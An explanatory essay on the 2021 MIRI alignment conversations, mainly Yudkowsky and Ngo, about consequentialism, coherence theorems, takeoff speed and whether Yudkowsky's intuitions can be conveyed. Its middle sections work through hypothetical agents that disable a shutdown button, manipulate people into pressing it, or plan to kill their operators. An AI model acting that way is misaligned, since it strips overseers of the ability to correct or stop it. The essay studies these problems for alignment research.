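# Claims of hard-to-transmit understanding in the 2021 MIRI alignment dialogues

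## The conversations, the people and the disagreement

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are chat logs in which about a dozen researchers argued over how hard it will be to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, started the chats in September 2021 and published them between November 2021 and February 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had been writing about the dangers of AI for about twenty years, takes part in nearly all of them. The people he argues with share much of his worry but are less confident that things will go badly.

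The conversations are about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. A cleaning robot is misaligned in a small way if its makers reward it for floors that look clean and it sweeps dirt under the carpet as a result. The speakers worry about the same kind of failure in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can learn and act across about as wide a range of tasks as humans, or wider. A single AGI system could write software, run a company and design a vaccine.

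### Format and publication

The talks took place on Discord, a chat service. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, moderated the ones between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo. These were typed in stretches of roughly ninety minutes, with a break for a meal. Between sessions, Ngo and Soares wrote running summaries in Google documents, and the others disputed the wording line by line in comments. The published logs include the chat, the summaries and the comments.

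In the preface to the first log, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the editors call the transcripts a complete record of several Discord channels. They fixed typos and a few confusing sentences, moved some messages so that replies follow questions, and removed nothing of substance except the names of people who preferred not to appear. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, edited and posted the series, which appears on the discussion forum LessWrong as *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

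The first log went up on 15 November 2021 and the second three days later, according to the archive of GreaterWrong (2021), a mirror of LessWrong. The site's estimated reading time for the first log is 99 minutes. The last posts came out on 28 February 2022, the day before MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022). Five of the speakers then offered to answer readers' questions on 2 March, and the thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations: AMA / Discussion*, drew about 200 comments.

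Because the dialogues are raw, they preserve timestamped failed attempts to get a point across, which an author would usually cut from a polished essay. The rawness also makes the early parts a little misleading. In a note of 6 November, Yudkowsky wrote that he had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He said his replies therefore look evasive in places where he was answering an objection he expected to come later. He also asked readers not to present any one of his arguments as his main one.

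### Speakers and dates

Most of the speakers worked at the organisations then most active in studying AI risk. The Effective Altruism Forum's page for the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the main affiliations. Ngo was at OpenAI, the company behind the language model GPT-3. Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he had founded after leaving OpenAI. Rohin Shah worked on alignment at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Ajeya Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of the field, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy joined some of the discussions.

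MIRI dates the main conversations as follows.

| Dates in 2021 | Speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5–12 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | How hard alignment is for an AI strong enough to change the world's course |
| 14 September | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Whether Yudkowsky's central concept is any use for prediction |
| 14–15 September | Christiano, Yudkowsky | How suddenly AI will become powerful |
| 18–20 September | Soares, Tallinn, Yudkowsky | How an AGI would think; Soares's sharper version of Ngo's critique |
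| 20–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Shulman, Yudkowsky | The pace of AI progress, with concrete predictions |
| 23 September – 2 October | A larger group | Rules of thumb for forecasting technology |
| 25 September | Ngo, with replies | Ngo's written case for his own view |
| 4 October | Ngo, Yudkowsky | Scientific reasoning, and what an AI would need in order to save the world |
| 19 October – 27 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | Near-term predictions and the evolution of human intelligence |
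| 6–14 November | Shah, Yudkowsky | Why alignment might carry over to new situations less well than ability does |

Nearly all of the discussion took place before any of it was published. Only the last exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky continued after the first publication.

### Where Yudkowsky and Ngo started

Yudkowsky opened the first session by saying that alignment is "really actually quite extremely difficult". His argument begins with a deadline. He expected that once AGI existed and its owners could scale it up to dangerous levels, in the best case only a few groups would have it for between three months and two years. After that, too many groups would have it, and one of them would scale it up far enough to destroy the world. He concluded that somebody would have to use an early AGI to stop the rest.

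He called such a use a pivotal act, meaning one strong enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His usual example is an AGI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to melt all GPUs, the chips AI runs on. He gave this example to show how powerful the act would have to be, not as a proposal, and said he had a different act in mind for which an AGI would be easier to align. He argued that if people could do something sufficient without AGI, they could do it today, and he knew of nothing that would work.

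The makers of that AGI would then have to align it on the first attempt, since a serious mistake at that level would kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought people could build a safe superintelligence by simple methods that work if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but that nobody would find those methods in time.

In Yudkowsky's view, consequentialism makes the machine dangerous. Here the word means choosing actions or plans by the outcomes they lead to, as a route planner does when it picks the road with the earliest arrival, and not the moral theory it usually names. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Practically a Book Review* (2022), translates it for lay readers as "agent-like". That is close, but Yudkowsky's meaning is a little wider, because he counts any plan that reliably brings about an outcome as consequentialist, whatever sort of system produced it and whether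 or not that system wants anything.

The formal picture behind the idea is expected utility, a rule for ranking choices. For each action, take the value U of every possible outcome, multiply it by the probability P of that outcome given the action, and add up the results:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

A one-in-ten chance of something worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 10, so it beats a guaranteed 8. Yudkowsky did not suppose that a dangerous AI must do this calculation explicitly. Humans don't, and he thought their actions work only to the extent that they roughly approximate it.

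When Ngo summarised Yudkowsky as holding that alignment techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that he was not making an unconditional prediction. He wrote that, on present courses of action, humanity seemed to be well over an order of magnitude away from surviving, unless a miracle occurred. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from the same month, he called the situation "incredibly grim" and said he saw no way out through hard work alone.

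The available numerical estimate is in Soares (2021), *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, which MIRI recommends as a good distillation of its leadership's views. It replies to a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy that divided the risk up to 2070 into three steps: capable planning AI becomes feasible and affordable; AI that doesn't seek power over people turns out much harder to build than AI that does seek it but still looks worth deploying; and the deployed power-seeking AI disempowers humanity. Soares gave these steps probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, each assuming the steps before it, for a combined probability of about 77%. Carlsmith's figure for the same three steps was about 5%. Soares called his estimates quick and dirty, and thought they came out a bit low.

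Ngo agreed that aligning arbitrarily capable AI looks very hard, but he doubted that people would have to face the problem in that form, because at some point AI systems would be doing most of the work. He described himself as fairly uncertain about how hard the problem would be, across a broad range of possibilities, and thought that the last decade's evidence on some of the most important variables pointed towards an easier problem.

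Ngo's main evidence was GPT-3. It could do a fair amount of reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals, which suggested to him that people might build systems much better than humans at understanding the world and much worse at acting on it. He would have been significantly less optimistic if language models had learned to reason only after training in complex environments where they had to act. He also argued that humans are a poor guide to AI because evolution shaped their brains for surviving and competing, and hardly at all for doing science. An AI that learned from scientific problems might therefore learn the science without developing a desire for power. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, his written case of 25 September, he began by noting that AI had solved a number of "grand challenges", including chess, with systems far less general than people had thought necessary.

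Ngo proposed his own pivotal act: having AI make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this was among the worst candidates, because an AI that solves alignment has to think about writing AI code and about human psychology, and he would rather have an AI that thought only about nanotechnology. Ngo immediately said that this seemed to be a crux for him, meaning that changing his mind about it would change his overall view.

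The underlying dispute was about whether an AI could acquire some abilities without acquiring others. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's hope to training a system to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones. The two tasks are so similar that whatever training finds for the first will nearly work for the second. He thought proving theorems, chipping stone handaxes and manipulating people also share a core, which he called deep problem-solving patterns. In his view, GPT-3 had instead mostly memorised a vast number of shallow patterns, so its harmlessness was weak evidence about future systems. He allowed that an AI that only produced machine-checkable proofs might well be powerful without being dangerous in this way. If such proofs could save the world, he would drop everything else and work on that approach, but he couldn't think of a proof that would.

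Yudkowsky was defending a definite claim, while Ngo was defending a spread of possibilities. Yudkowsky argued that anyone with a vague enough picture of the problem can find room in it for a solution, so it is better to ask where a person's knowledge, rather than their ignorance, implies that alignment should be doable. Ngo called that a fair point, but answered that the demand for a pivotal act "builds in doom by default" because it requires the optimist to name the winning move in advance. Both remarks seem right whatever one's position, but neither settles who should carry the burden of proof.

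Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In a soft takeoff, AI might transform one industry after another over a decade or more before any system could overpower humanity. In a hard takeoff, a laboratory's system might go from a curiosity to a world-ending threat within months. Christiano argued that the essential technology already existed in systems like GPT-3 and that its effects would grow gradually and predictably as developers added computing power. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody worked it out, the result would come as a surprise and advance quickly.

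### Grounds the listener could not inspect

Much of this is ordinary argument, with premises that a reader can accept or reject. But the car comparison works only for someone who already sees theorem-proving and taking over the world as no more different than a red car and a blue one, and Ngo doubted that they were so alike. About half an hour into the first session, Yudkowsky said that the reason lay in a deep theoretical grasp of intelligence that was hard to convey. Some forty minutes later, Ngo suggested that they dig into what the tasks have in common. Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone. He said he could barely get quantum mechanics across to some people, and that other things, apparently much harder, "defeat my abilities as an explainer". Later that day he added that a learner might need homework exercises, and that he had not worked out what they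 should be.

This puts listeners in an awkward position, because Yudkowsky makes a very confident forecast about the end of the world and says that part of his evidence is an understanding he can't pass on. Ngo first responded by offering to restate Yudkowsky's position as best he could, or to compare what each of them expected from AI over the next few years. What did Yudkowsky say about the grounds he couldn't share, and how could Ngo, Christiano and Shah test them without sharing his understanding?

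Fourteen years before the dialogues, Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* that explanations fail because of inferential distance, the number of unshared steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to say. He argued that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people, without writing, where everyone had the same background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but didn't have to explain what an oasis is. A modern science may rest on a hundred steps that outsiders don't know, yet people still talk as though one step were enough. If a biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation, the physicist will find this persuasive, knowing what simple explanations have achieved since Newton. To someone who doesn't know that history, it sounds like a mildly interesting remark, and the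 biologist sounds arrogant.

He offered no experimental evidence for the evolutionary part, but the practical advice doesn't depend on it. A clear argument has to start from what the audience already accepts and lay out every step from there. Explainers who fail have usually gone back one step when they needed to go back two or more. He also warned speakers not to hint that they are a dozen steps ahead or have special background knowledge, because the audience will only find it condescending.

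In September 2021 Yudkowsky did much more than hint, and he made a stronger claim than he had in 2007. A patient speaker can cover the inferential distance he described in 2007 by writing out the missing steps. He told Ngo that a person could be "flatly told" the steps and still not see the pattern they were about.

Either version would explain Ngo's doubts if Yudkowsky was right about AI. But a listener would have the same doubts, and hear the same apology for the lack of an explanation, if Yudkowsky's intuition was vivid and sincerely held but wrong. The 2007 essay has advice for speakers on how to be understood, but none for listeners on how to tell these two cases apart.

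## Yudkowsky's claim that seeing consequentialism takes exercises

In the conversations of 5 and 8 September 2021, Yudkowsky couldn't get across his idea of what hard tasks have in common. He thought that proving theorems, doing science and taking over the world are all searches for actions whose results score well by some standard. A mathematician looks for lemmas that lead to the theorem. A scientist looks for an experiment whose result will depend on which hypothesis is true. Someone who wants power looks for moves that will gain it. This is why he expected an AI trained hard enough on one of these tasks to pick up the others.

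### What training finds first

Ngo and Yudkowsky returned several times over the two days to the example of red and blue cars. Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers to improve their scores, would find a general driver before one that could drive only red cars. His reason was that steering does not depend on the paint. The makers could then try to get the system to refuse blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them. Yudkowsky did not think that an AI must drive a blue car at some point in order to drive red ones, and he accepted that somebody could in principle build a red-car driver that is totally incapable of driving a blue car.

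Yudkowsky argued that the abilities to prove theorems and to conquer are very closely related because a hard problem breaks up into many subproblems, and one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all is easier to stumble on than a separate trick for each. His evidence was human evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the genes that made them good at these things also made them able to build nuclear power plants, though no one had ever been selected for building one.

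Ngo answered that human genes pass on very little of what parents know, so every child has to learn about the world afresh, which favours general learning. Neural networks aren't trained under this restriction. On 5 September Yudkowsky had agreed that this bottleneck is a reason why humans generalise, and that a theorem-prover built without it might generalise more slowly. When Ngo raised it again three days later, in response to the power plants example, Yudkowsky didn't understand him. Soares explained what Ngo meant, and Ngo moved on because he felt they had already discussed it. The point deserved more discussion, since it's a concrete reason why the one known example of general intelligence might mislead.

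### Perpetual motion, polarised light and adding apples

Ngo asked more than once what the shared patterns were. After the break on 5 September he put the question on a short list, and Yudkowsky said that he had been working with Cotra on a way to convey the same intuitions. Yudkowsky had learned from that work how much there was to cover, and he was reluctant to cover it again in a chat. He offered to try briefly, but the conversation moved to other topics, and at the end of the session they postponed the explanation. On 8 September Yudkowsky began by saying why he expected an explanation to fail.

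Yudkowsky first described people who try to build perpetual motion machines. You can argue someone out of one design, but they come back with more complicated ones until they can no longer follow the refutation. Yudkowsky thought that people with ideas for safe AI did the same thing. They invented a slightly new form of consequentialist thinking and claimed it wasn't consequentialism. In his view, they lacked the general law, and he couldn't teach it to them by refuting one design after another.

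He also retold a story by the physicist Richard Feynman about students who had learned that "a medium with an index" polarises the light it reflects. The index measures how strongly a material bends light. Water has one, but it hadn't occurred to the students that sunlight reflected off water would be polarised. Yudkowsky thought people had learned about consequentialism in the same way, as a crisp formal object, and so didn't expect to meet it anywhere else. He imagined an inventor asking why his engine should obey thermodynamics when it wasn't a Carnot engine, the idealised heat engine that physics textbooks use to teach the subject.

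Yudkowsky also compared being able to see consequentialism to understanding arithmetic. Some children see that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1 and realise at once that the order never matters. Others have to watch two apples and one apple go onto the table in both orders, and may then have to watch it again with banknotes. Yudkowsky remembered being young enough to add 3 to 5 by counting "5, 6, 7", and to think that a clever enough method might really get 7.

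These comparisons support the claim that someone can hear a true general statement and have no idea how to use it. They give weaker support to Yudkowsky's own case, because in each of them the learner can check the answer without the teacher, by watching the machine stop, seeing a polarising filter darken the glare on a pond, or counting the apples.

Yudkowsky called a cat hunting a mouse "a baby consequentialist", because it finds movements that end with the mouse in its claws even when the surroundings change, and he wondered what exercises would teach somebody to see that. Ngo answered that he saw something when he looked at a cat, but didn't know how well it matched Yudkowsky's concept. Neither of them mentioned an observation that would have told him.

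Ngo and Yudkowsky ran into the same trouble on 14 September. Ngo described an agent whose sense of honour leads it to pass up money. Yudkowsky suggested that honour might help the agent steer towards some outcome. Ngo pointed out that humans often don't see such things, for instance the instinct not to kill, as means to anything. Yudkowsky called this a defect in how well humans see their own consequentialist structure, not a departure from it. He may be right, since Ngo agreed that evolution had shaped these instincts. But if the teacher can count every apparent exception as another instance, the student can't tell whether he is learning to see a pattern or to apply a word. This is part of why Ngo later asked for successful predictions instead.

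### Where the insight came from

When Yudkowsky said that the lesson needed homework, Ngo offered to switch from "skeptical-discussion-mode" to "learning-mode". He asked what the closest thing to real consequentialism in humans was. He also asked whether Yudkowsky was warning him against rejecting the idea because he thought he understood it, or against concluding that the concept made no sense because the explanation made no sense to him. Yudkowsky said it was more that people kept inventing perpetual motion machines.

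Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky could trace the belief's origins and how it had developed from his earlier beliefs. This was probably the best question of the day, since a listener can assess the history of a belief even when the belief itself can't be conveyed. Yudkowsky didn't answer immediately, but he gave a partial answer about fifty minutes later.

In 2002 or 2003, Yudkowsky wrote an unpublished story about time travel in a universe that has to stay consistent. Whatever happens inside the time loop must end with the traveller going back and starting it, so events unfolded as though something had planned them. For example, the people who built the time machine died, because if they had lived they wouldn't have let the traveller go. Yudkowsky already had two examples of powerful optimisation, human intelligence and evolution, but they hadn't been enough for him to form the general idea.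 The story gave him a third, in which no mind or organism did the steering, and this "caused it to finally click".

Yudkowsky later tried to convey this understanding by telling people to imagine a paperclip-making AI as a mindless, malfunctioning time machine whose outputs happen to lead to more paperclips. He thought this failed because they hadn't done the homework he had. The episode makes clear that by homework he meant working through a case in detail until a pattern from other cases appears in it. It is weaker as evidence, because it records a feeling of insight, and people also have that feeling about wrong ideas.

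Yudkowsky also attributed some of the difficulty to talent. He said he happened to have extra mathematical talent in this area, just as his colleague Marcello was better than he was at formally proving theorems, and that most people would need many more exercises than he had done. That would make it hard for him to choose the exercises. He complained about people who looked up a theorem about utility, noticed that it assumed an infinite number of choices, and concluded that it was irrelevant. He couldn't remember ever coming close to that kind of mistake, so he didn't know how to stop others from making it.

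By 14 September Yudkowsky was calling it "a kind of idea that our civilization has lost". On 4 October, in a discussion with Ngo about whether GPT-3 could do science, he said that China spends vast sums on universities and journals but gets little real science, because the real method passes from mentor to student in "rare lineages and apprenticeships". He was explaining why scientific-sounding text isn't scientific progress, not defending his views on consequentialism. Still, if he's right about science, nobody should expect a few evenings of chat to convey a skill of this sort. But he gave little evidence for his claim about science, and by his own account his insight came from writing fiction, not from a mentor.

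### The trading loop

One of the exercises Yudkowsky named is to take an agent, possibly a human, whose choices supposedly can't fit expected utility, and work out how to pump money out of it. He suggested doing this a few dozen times. His own example, from 8 September, used fruit.

Suppose an agent has twenty apples and always prefers more apples to fewer. On Monday it trades five apples for two oranges, and on Tuesday it trades the two oranges for four apples. It now has nineteen apples and no oranges. If it keeps repeating these trades, it loses one apple each round. After sixteen rounds it has four apples, too few to make the first trade again.

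Now try to write down how much the agent values each holding, with u standing for the value. It accepted the first trade, so fifteen apples and two oranges must be worth at least as much to it as twenty apples. It accepted the second, so nineteen apples must be worth at least as much as fifteen apples and two oranges:

u(19 apples) ≥ u(15 apples and 2 oranges) ≥ u(20 apples)

But the agent prefers twenty apples to nineteen, so no set of values fits its choices. Choices are coherent if no series of trades leaves the chooser with a sure loss.

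Yudkowsky wanted his students to see coherence in places with no trading, such as a cat that walks across a room without tripping over itself, or a long chain of arithmetic that still ends in a true statement about numbers. He said the pieces of reasoning in such a chain all point the same way, like photons in a laser, and Soares later extended the comparison. Yudkowsky thought that training an AI out of self-defeating loops makes its parts pull together in the same way, and that a capable system gets its power from this.

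A reader can check every step of the loop, which makes it a better exercise than looking at a cat. But whether the agent loses depends on what it wants. If it enjoys trading, or if its tastes have changed, it hasn't lost anything it cares about. The loop also involves no uncertainty, so it can't show that an agent should weigh outcomes by their probability, as expected utility requires.

### The shutdown button

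In another exercise, the student tries to invent an agent that lets people press a shutdown button but doesn't try to make them press it. Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and Yudkowsky thought it was "unnatural" for anything good at optimising.

A hypothetical agent that values only paperclips will make 100 of them if it keeps running, and none if people press its shutdown button first. It thinks there is a 10% chance that they will. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 = 90 paperclips, and disabling it has an expected value of 100. So the agent disables the button, although nobody gave it a desire to survive.

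The obvious fix, rewarding the agent for shutting down, can give it a reason to make people press the button. If a press is worth 150 to the agent, its best option is to bring one about, perhaps by frightening people.

If a press is worth exactly as much as the 100 paperclips the agent expects to make, the agent is indifferent to a press, as the designer wanted, but only until its expectations change. If it finds a better method and expects to make 120, it wants the button gone. If a machine breaks and it expects only 80, it wants somebody to press the button. The designer can fix this by making the reward for a press match whatever the agent currently expects from carrying on. The agent then stays indifferent to a press, but it also doesn't care whether the button works. If maintaining the wiring means making one fewer paperclip, the agent lets it fail, because it prefers 100 paperclips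 to 99.

Yudkowsky mentioned a cleverer approach by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, which is to leave the agent uncertain about what people value, so that it learns something when they press the button. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 90% chance of being worth 100 and a 10% chance of being a disaster worth −200, and that people will press the button only if it's a disaster. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 with the button disabled and 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 with the button working, so the agent keeps the button. This approach can fail once the agent has learned everything it expects to learn from people. If it is now certain that the plan is worth 100, but thinks there is a 5% chance that people will press the button by mistake, the working button lowers the expected value from 100 to 95, so the agent disables it. Yudkowsky called this the problem of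 fully updated deference.

He reported that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days proposing increasingly complicated designs, all of which the others shot down. He also dismissed papers from people outside MIRI that occasionally claimed a solution. In his caricature of one such paper, the system didn't learn to avoid shutdown because it couldn't plan for situations it had never been in and nobody had trained it on shutdowns. Repeated failure by people who wanted to succeed is some evidence that the problem is hard. But every design worked through above assumes an agent that maximises a single expected value, and a sceptic would drop that assumption.

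Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself. He said people have to work within an expected-utility framework to do the exercises, and afterwards they reply that they will simply build an agent that's good at optimising and doesn't use explicit expected utilities. He would then have to teach them that any capable agent works because of the same structure, whether or not anyone wrote utilities into it, which is what the exercises were meant to teach. The exercises can train somebody to recognise a pattern, but they aren't a reason to believe that powerful AI will have it unless something else shows that capable agents must be roughly coherent.

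### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky thought that much of this understanding came from mathematics. He told Ngo that a dozen mathematical "spotlights" all point at utility, and that people have occasionally looked for alternatives but know of only one such structure. He had set out the argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which opens with the question of why expected utility should be the best way of making decisions, but he admitted to Ngo that the page hadn't been enough to teach people. Before the dialogues, Shah had denied that coherence arguments show that advanced AI will tend to pursue goals, and Grace (2021) had replied to him in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

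In the most direct criticism, *There are no coherence theorems* (February 2023), Elliott Thornley examined the results that people in AI safety cite and found that none of them states what people cite them for. The supposed theorem is that an agent whose choices don't fit expected utility is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse than another available strategy in some way the agent cares about, and better in none. In the comments on Thornley's piece, a list of examples of the disputed claim includes Yudkowsky's suggestion of money-pumping as homework.

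The best-known of these results, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they obey four axioms. The result doesn't mention losses, so linking the axioms to losses requires an argument like the fruit loop for each axiom. Thornley thinks this fails for the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent facing any two options either to prefer one or to be exactly indifferent. Someone might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But the extra dollar may well not settle the choice, in which case they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

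A trader can try to exploit the gap. Someone who owns an egg and a dollar has no preference between that pair and the album, so they might swap. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they might swap again and end up a dollar poorer. But they don't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like strictly less than one you have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg and the dollar will then keep the album. Thornley proves that the policy never requires people to act against their preferences, provided that their strict preferences are transitive (if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C), they know in advance which trades they will meet, and they can reason backwards from the last one. People who follow it avoid every trap of this kind without maximising expected utility.

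Yudkowsky replied under the post that when an agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete his cycle, since the agent presumably wouldn't object. Thornley answered that an agent with this policy would object. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete case of incoherent behaviour that wasn't self-defeating, and they didn't agree on what would count as one.

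Soares had a different reply, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth reports in *Why Not Subagents?* Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences is like a committee whose members each maximise their own utility. Soares answered that the members would make contracts, which would fill in the gaps until the committee was itself a utility maximiser. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth 2024) returns to the subject with a small model in which each action leads to exactly one next state and values attach to the state at a final time. The model at least makes explicit the assumption about what the agent wants.

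Thornley's criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks that mathematics alone forces a powerful AI to maximise expected utility. It also makes the shutdown exercise an open question again. An agent with a gap in its preferences between shutting down and carrying on might not care whether carrying on is worth 80 or 120, so a small change wouldn't tempt it to touch the button. It is still unclear whether developers could train an agent to have such a gap and keep it.

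It counts less against Yudkowsky's claim to Ngo that training tends to remove self-defeating behaviour and leaves something that roughly resembles expected utility. An agent with one or two gaps could be about as dangerous as an agent with none, though one with many might behave quite differently. Someone who had done every money-pump exercise perfectly would still not know which kind of agent training is likely to produce.

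### Ngo's hypothetical planner

Yudkowsky made up his most persuasive exercise on the spot. On 8 September Ngo asked why a planning system couldn't be non-consequentialist about which plans it outputs, if the visual cortex can be non-consequentialist about which objects it recognises. Yudkowsky said that this felt like another "look at the water" moment, and asked Ngo to predict the answer. Ngo guessed that a system trained on people's feedback about its plans might learn to make plans that get good feedback instead of good plans.

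Yudkowsky said Ngo was asking for "nonwet water", because a plan is already a path through time to an outcome. He held that the consequentialism is in the work, regardless of what does it. Even a time machine with no thoughts would be consequentialist in his sense if it output plans.

Ngo tried again with a sharper case. He described a system that receives a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. If the situation is hypothetical, the plan would work there, but the system isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. Ngo thought this was different from an agent pursuing goals in its real situation, and in his notes two days later he described the planner as doing consequentialist reasoning without itself being a consequentialist.

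Yudkowsky granted that such a system was a coherent idea and might be less dangerous, if anyone could build it. He doubted that ordinary training would produce a planner that cared only about hypothetical cases, and he noted that a plan that would kill its operators in the hypothetical case might kill the real ones too. His exercise was to imagine giving the safe-seeming planner the real world as its hypothetical situation, without changing anything inside it. He argued that the planner would then be very dangerous, so it must have been very close to dangerous before. Soares replied that the planner would still only describe a plan, while the frightening agent would carry it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that a single line of code could remove this difference.

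Anyone can do this exercise in a minute without accepting anything about utility. Ngo responded that they were getting closer to agreement. He accepted that there was no fundamental difference between the part of a plan that solves the problem and the part that manipulates whoever has to carry it out. He wanted to know whether training could get a system to spend 99% of its time on solving the problem and 1% on manipulation. Yudkowsky replied that a system that designs nanomachines and spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators is lethal.

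That reply is hard to argue with, but Ngo's percentages were only an illustration. He was asking what training tends to produce in systems a little above human level, much as he had asked about theorem-provers in the first session. The planner exercise shows how small the difference is between a safe design and a dangerous one, but it does not show which one a developer would get. At the end of that day's discussion, Ngo said that he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views about consequentialism, "if not the actual details and texture".

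## Ngo's request for successful predictions

Ngo and Yudkowsky talked again on 14 September 2021, in a conversation MIRI published as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on AI capability gains*. Ngo understood the outline of Yudkowsky's view of consequentialism but couldn't tell whether the part he didn't understand was sound. So he looked for evidence he could judge without understanding that part. He asked how one of Yudkowsky's earlier ideas had fared, and then what correct predictions had come from the current one.

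### The debate with Robin Hanson

The earlier idea was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at making further improvements. Yudkowsky defended it against the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011. MIRI published the debate in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" was their word for the result Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, quotes him defining it as a local jump in capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades, that leaves one AI far smarter than anything else around. Hanson expected slower progress through many separate advances.

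By 2021 AI had advanced quickly, but developers had achieved this by training large neural networks with huge amounts of computing power. None of the networks had redesigned itself. Hanson had not foreseen this either. He had thought AI would be able to use Cyc, a database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky thinks his predictions held up better than Hanson's, and he may well be right.

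Ngo complained that Yudkowsky had trusted one powerful abstraction too much and thought too little about how messy such abstractions get when applied to the real world. He suspected Yudkowsky was making the same mistake about consequentialism. They agreed that a strongly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but Ngo thought other things might shape events before anyone built one, much as large neural networks had arrived before any self-improving AI.

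Yudkowsky admitted a mistake but described it differently. Under what he calls the Law of Earlier Failure, people usually fail at some boring early point, before they reach the interesting problem they enjoy worrying about. A start-up may worry about serving a million users and then fail because it can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Its ideas about serving a million users weren't wrong, since it never got far enough to need them. In 2008 Yudkowsky had picked his most powerful argument against Hanson, which was self-improvement. He missed that Hanson's case for slow progress could fail sooner and for a duller reason, which was that somebody could use 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem and make real progress. On this account his old argument was right about self-improvement, but something else happened first. He thought his main failure was letting the audience, who were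 nodding along to Hanson, influence him. He had been thinking about how to persuade them when he should have been asking how reality might differ from his own beliefs in either direction.

The distinction between a wrong argument about the right subject and a right argument about the wrong subject seemed mainly semantic to Ngo. Yudkowsky insisted that the two teach different lessons. Ngo then replied that anyone who uses an abstraction to forecast the future also assumes that nothing else will break it or make it much less relevant. If that assumption counts as part of the argument, he said, a right argument about the wrong subject is a wrong argument. Yudkowsky said "Sure" and added that people should learn to state such assumptions out loud.

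Yudkowsky conceded more here than his tone suggests. As Ngo pointed out, Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction needs the same assumption about consequentialism. Ngo also argued that learning of some surprising future revolution in AI should make the assumption harder to believe, even for people who don't know what the revolution will be. Yudkowsky replied that he had covered this by telling people to stay ready for a miracle, and asked why the surprise should come in that place. He said that counting on one helpful revolution was like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37. When Ngo asked whether he gave a miracle more or less than a 10% chance of saving humanity, Yudkowsky said less, largely because people were so unprepared to take advantage of one.

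The lottery comparison doesn't quite fit Ngo, who said he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong. With deep learning, capable AI arrived sooner and more easily than Yudkowsky had argued. That precedent is a reason to be less sure, though not a reason for optimism. Yudkowsky agreed that if he was wrong about other things, he might plausibly be wrong in a similar way.

Yudkowsky also said in his defence that he had always meant self-improvement to explain how an AGI would go far beyond human ability, not how AI would reach human ability. He still expected a sufficiently smart AGI to foom if its makers lost control of it. If so, events had not yet tested the 2008 argument. But in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* he wrote that he could now imagine AI getting somewhat past human level without self-improvement or other tricks "that I thought would be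 necessary". His surprise therefore extended to at least the lower end of the range his argument covered.

### Fifty minutes on predictions

Yudkowsky feared that his listeners had no experience of a generalisation that really works on new cases, and so heard "consequentialism" the way one might hear the claim that capitalism is responsible for everything wrong with the world. People can stretch that claim to fit any case, he argued, but can't use it to predict what will happen. He wrote that using generalisations that do work was "a lot of how I know what I know", so trying to convey the real source of his knowledge felt doomed.

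After the break, Ngo asked how much predictive power this kind of insight gave, and whether the successes of economics were evidence for expected utility. Yudkowsky thought economics was far too narrow. He considered the Apollo programme much deeper evidence, because natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna and they had ended up going to the moon. He had argued earlier that this could happen because the human brain is large but the coherence in it is simple, and a simple pattern can carry over to situations that are only weakly similar.

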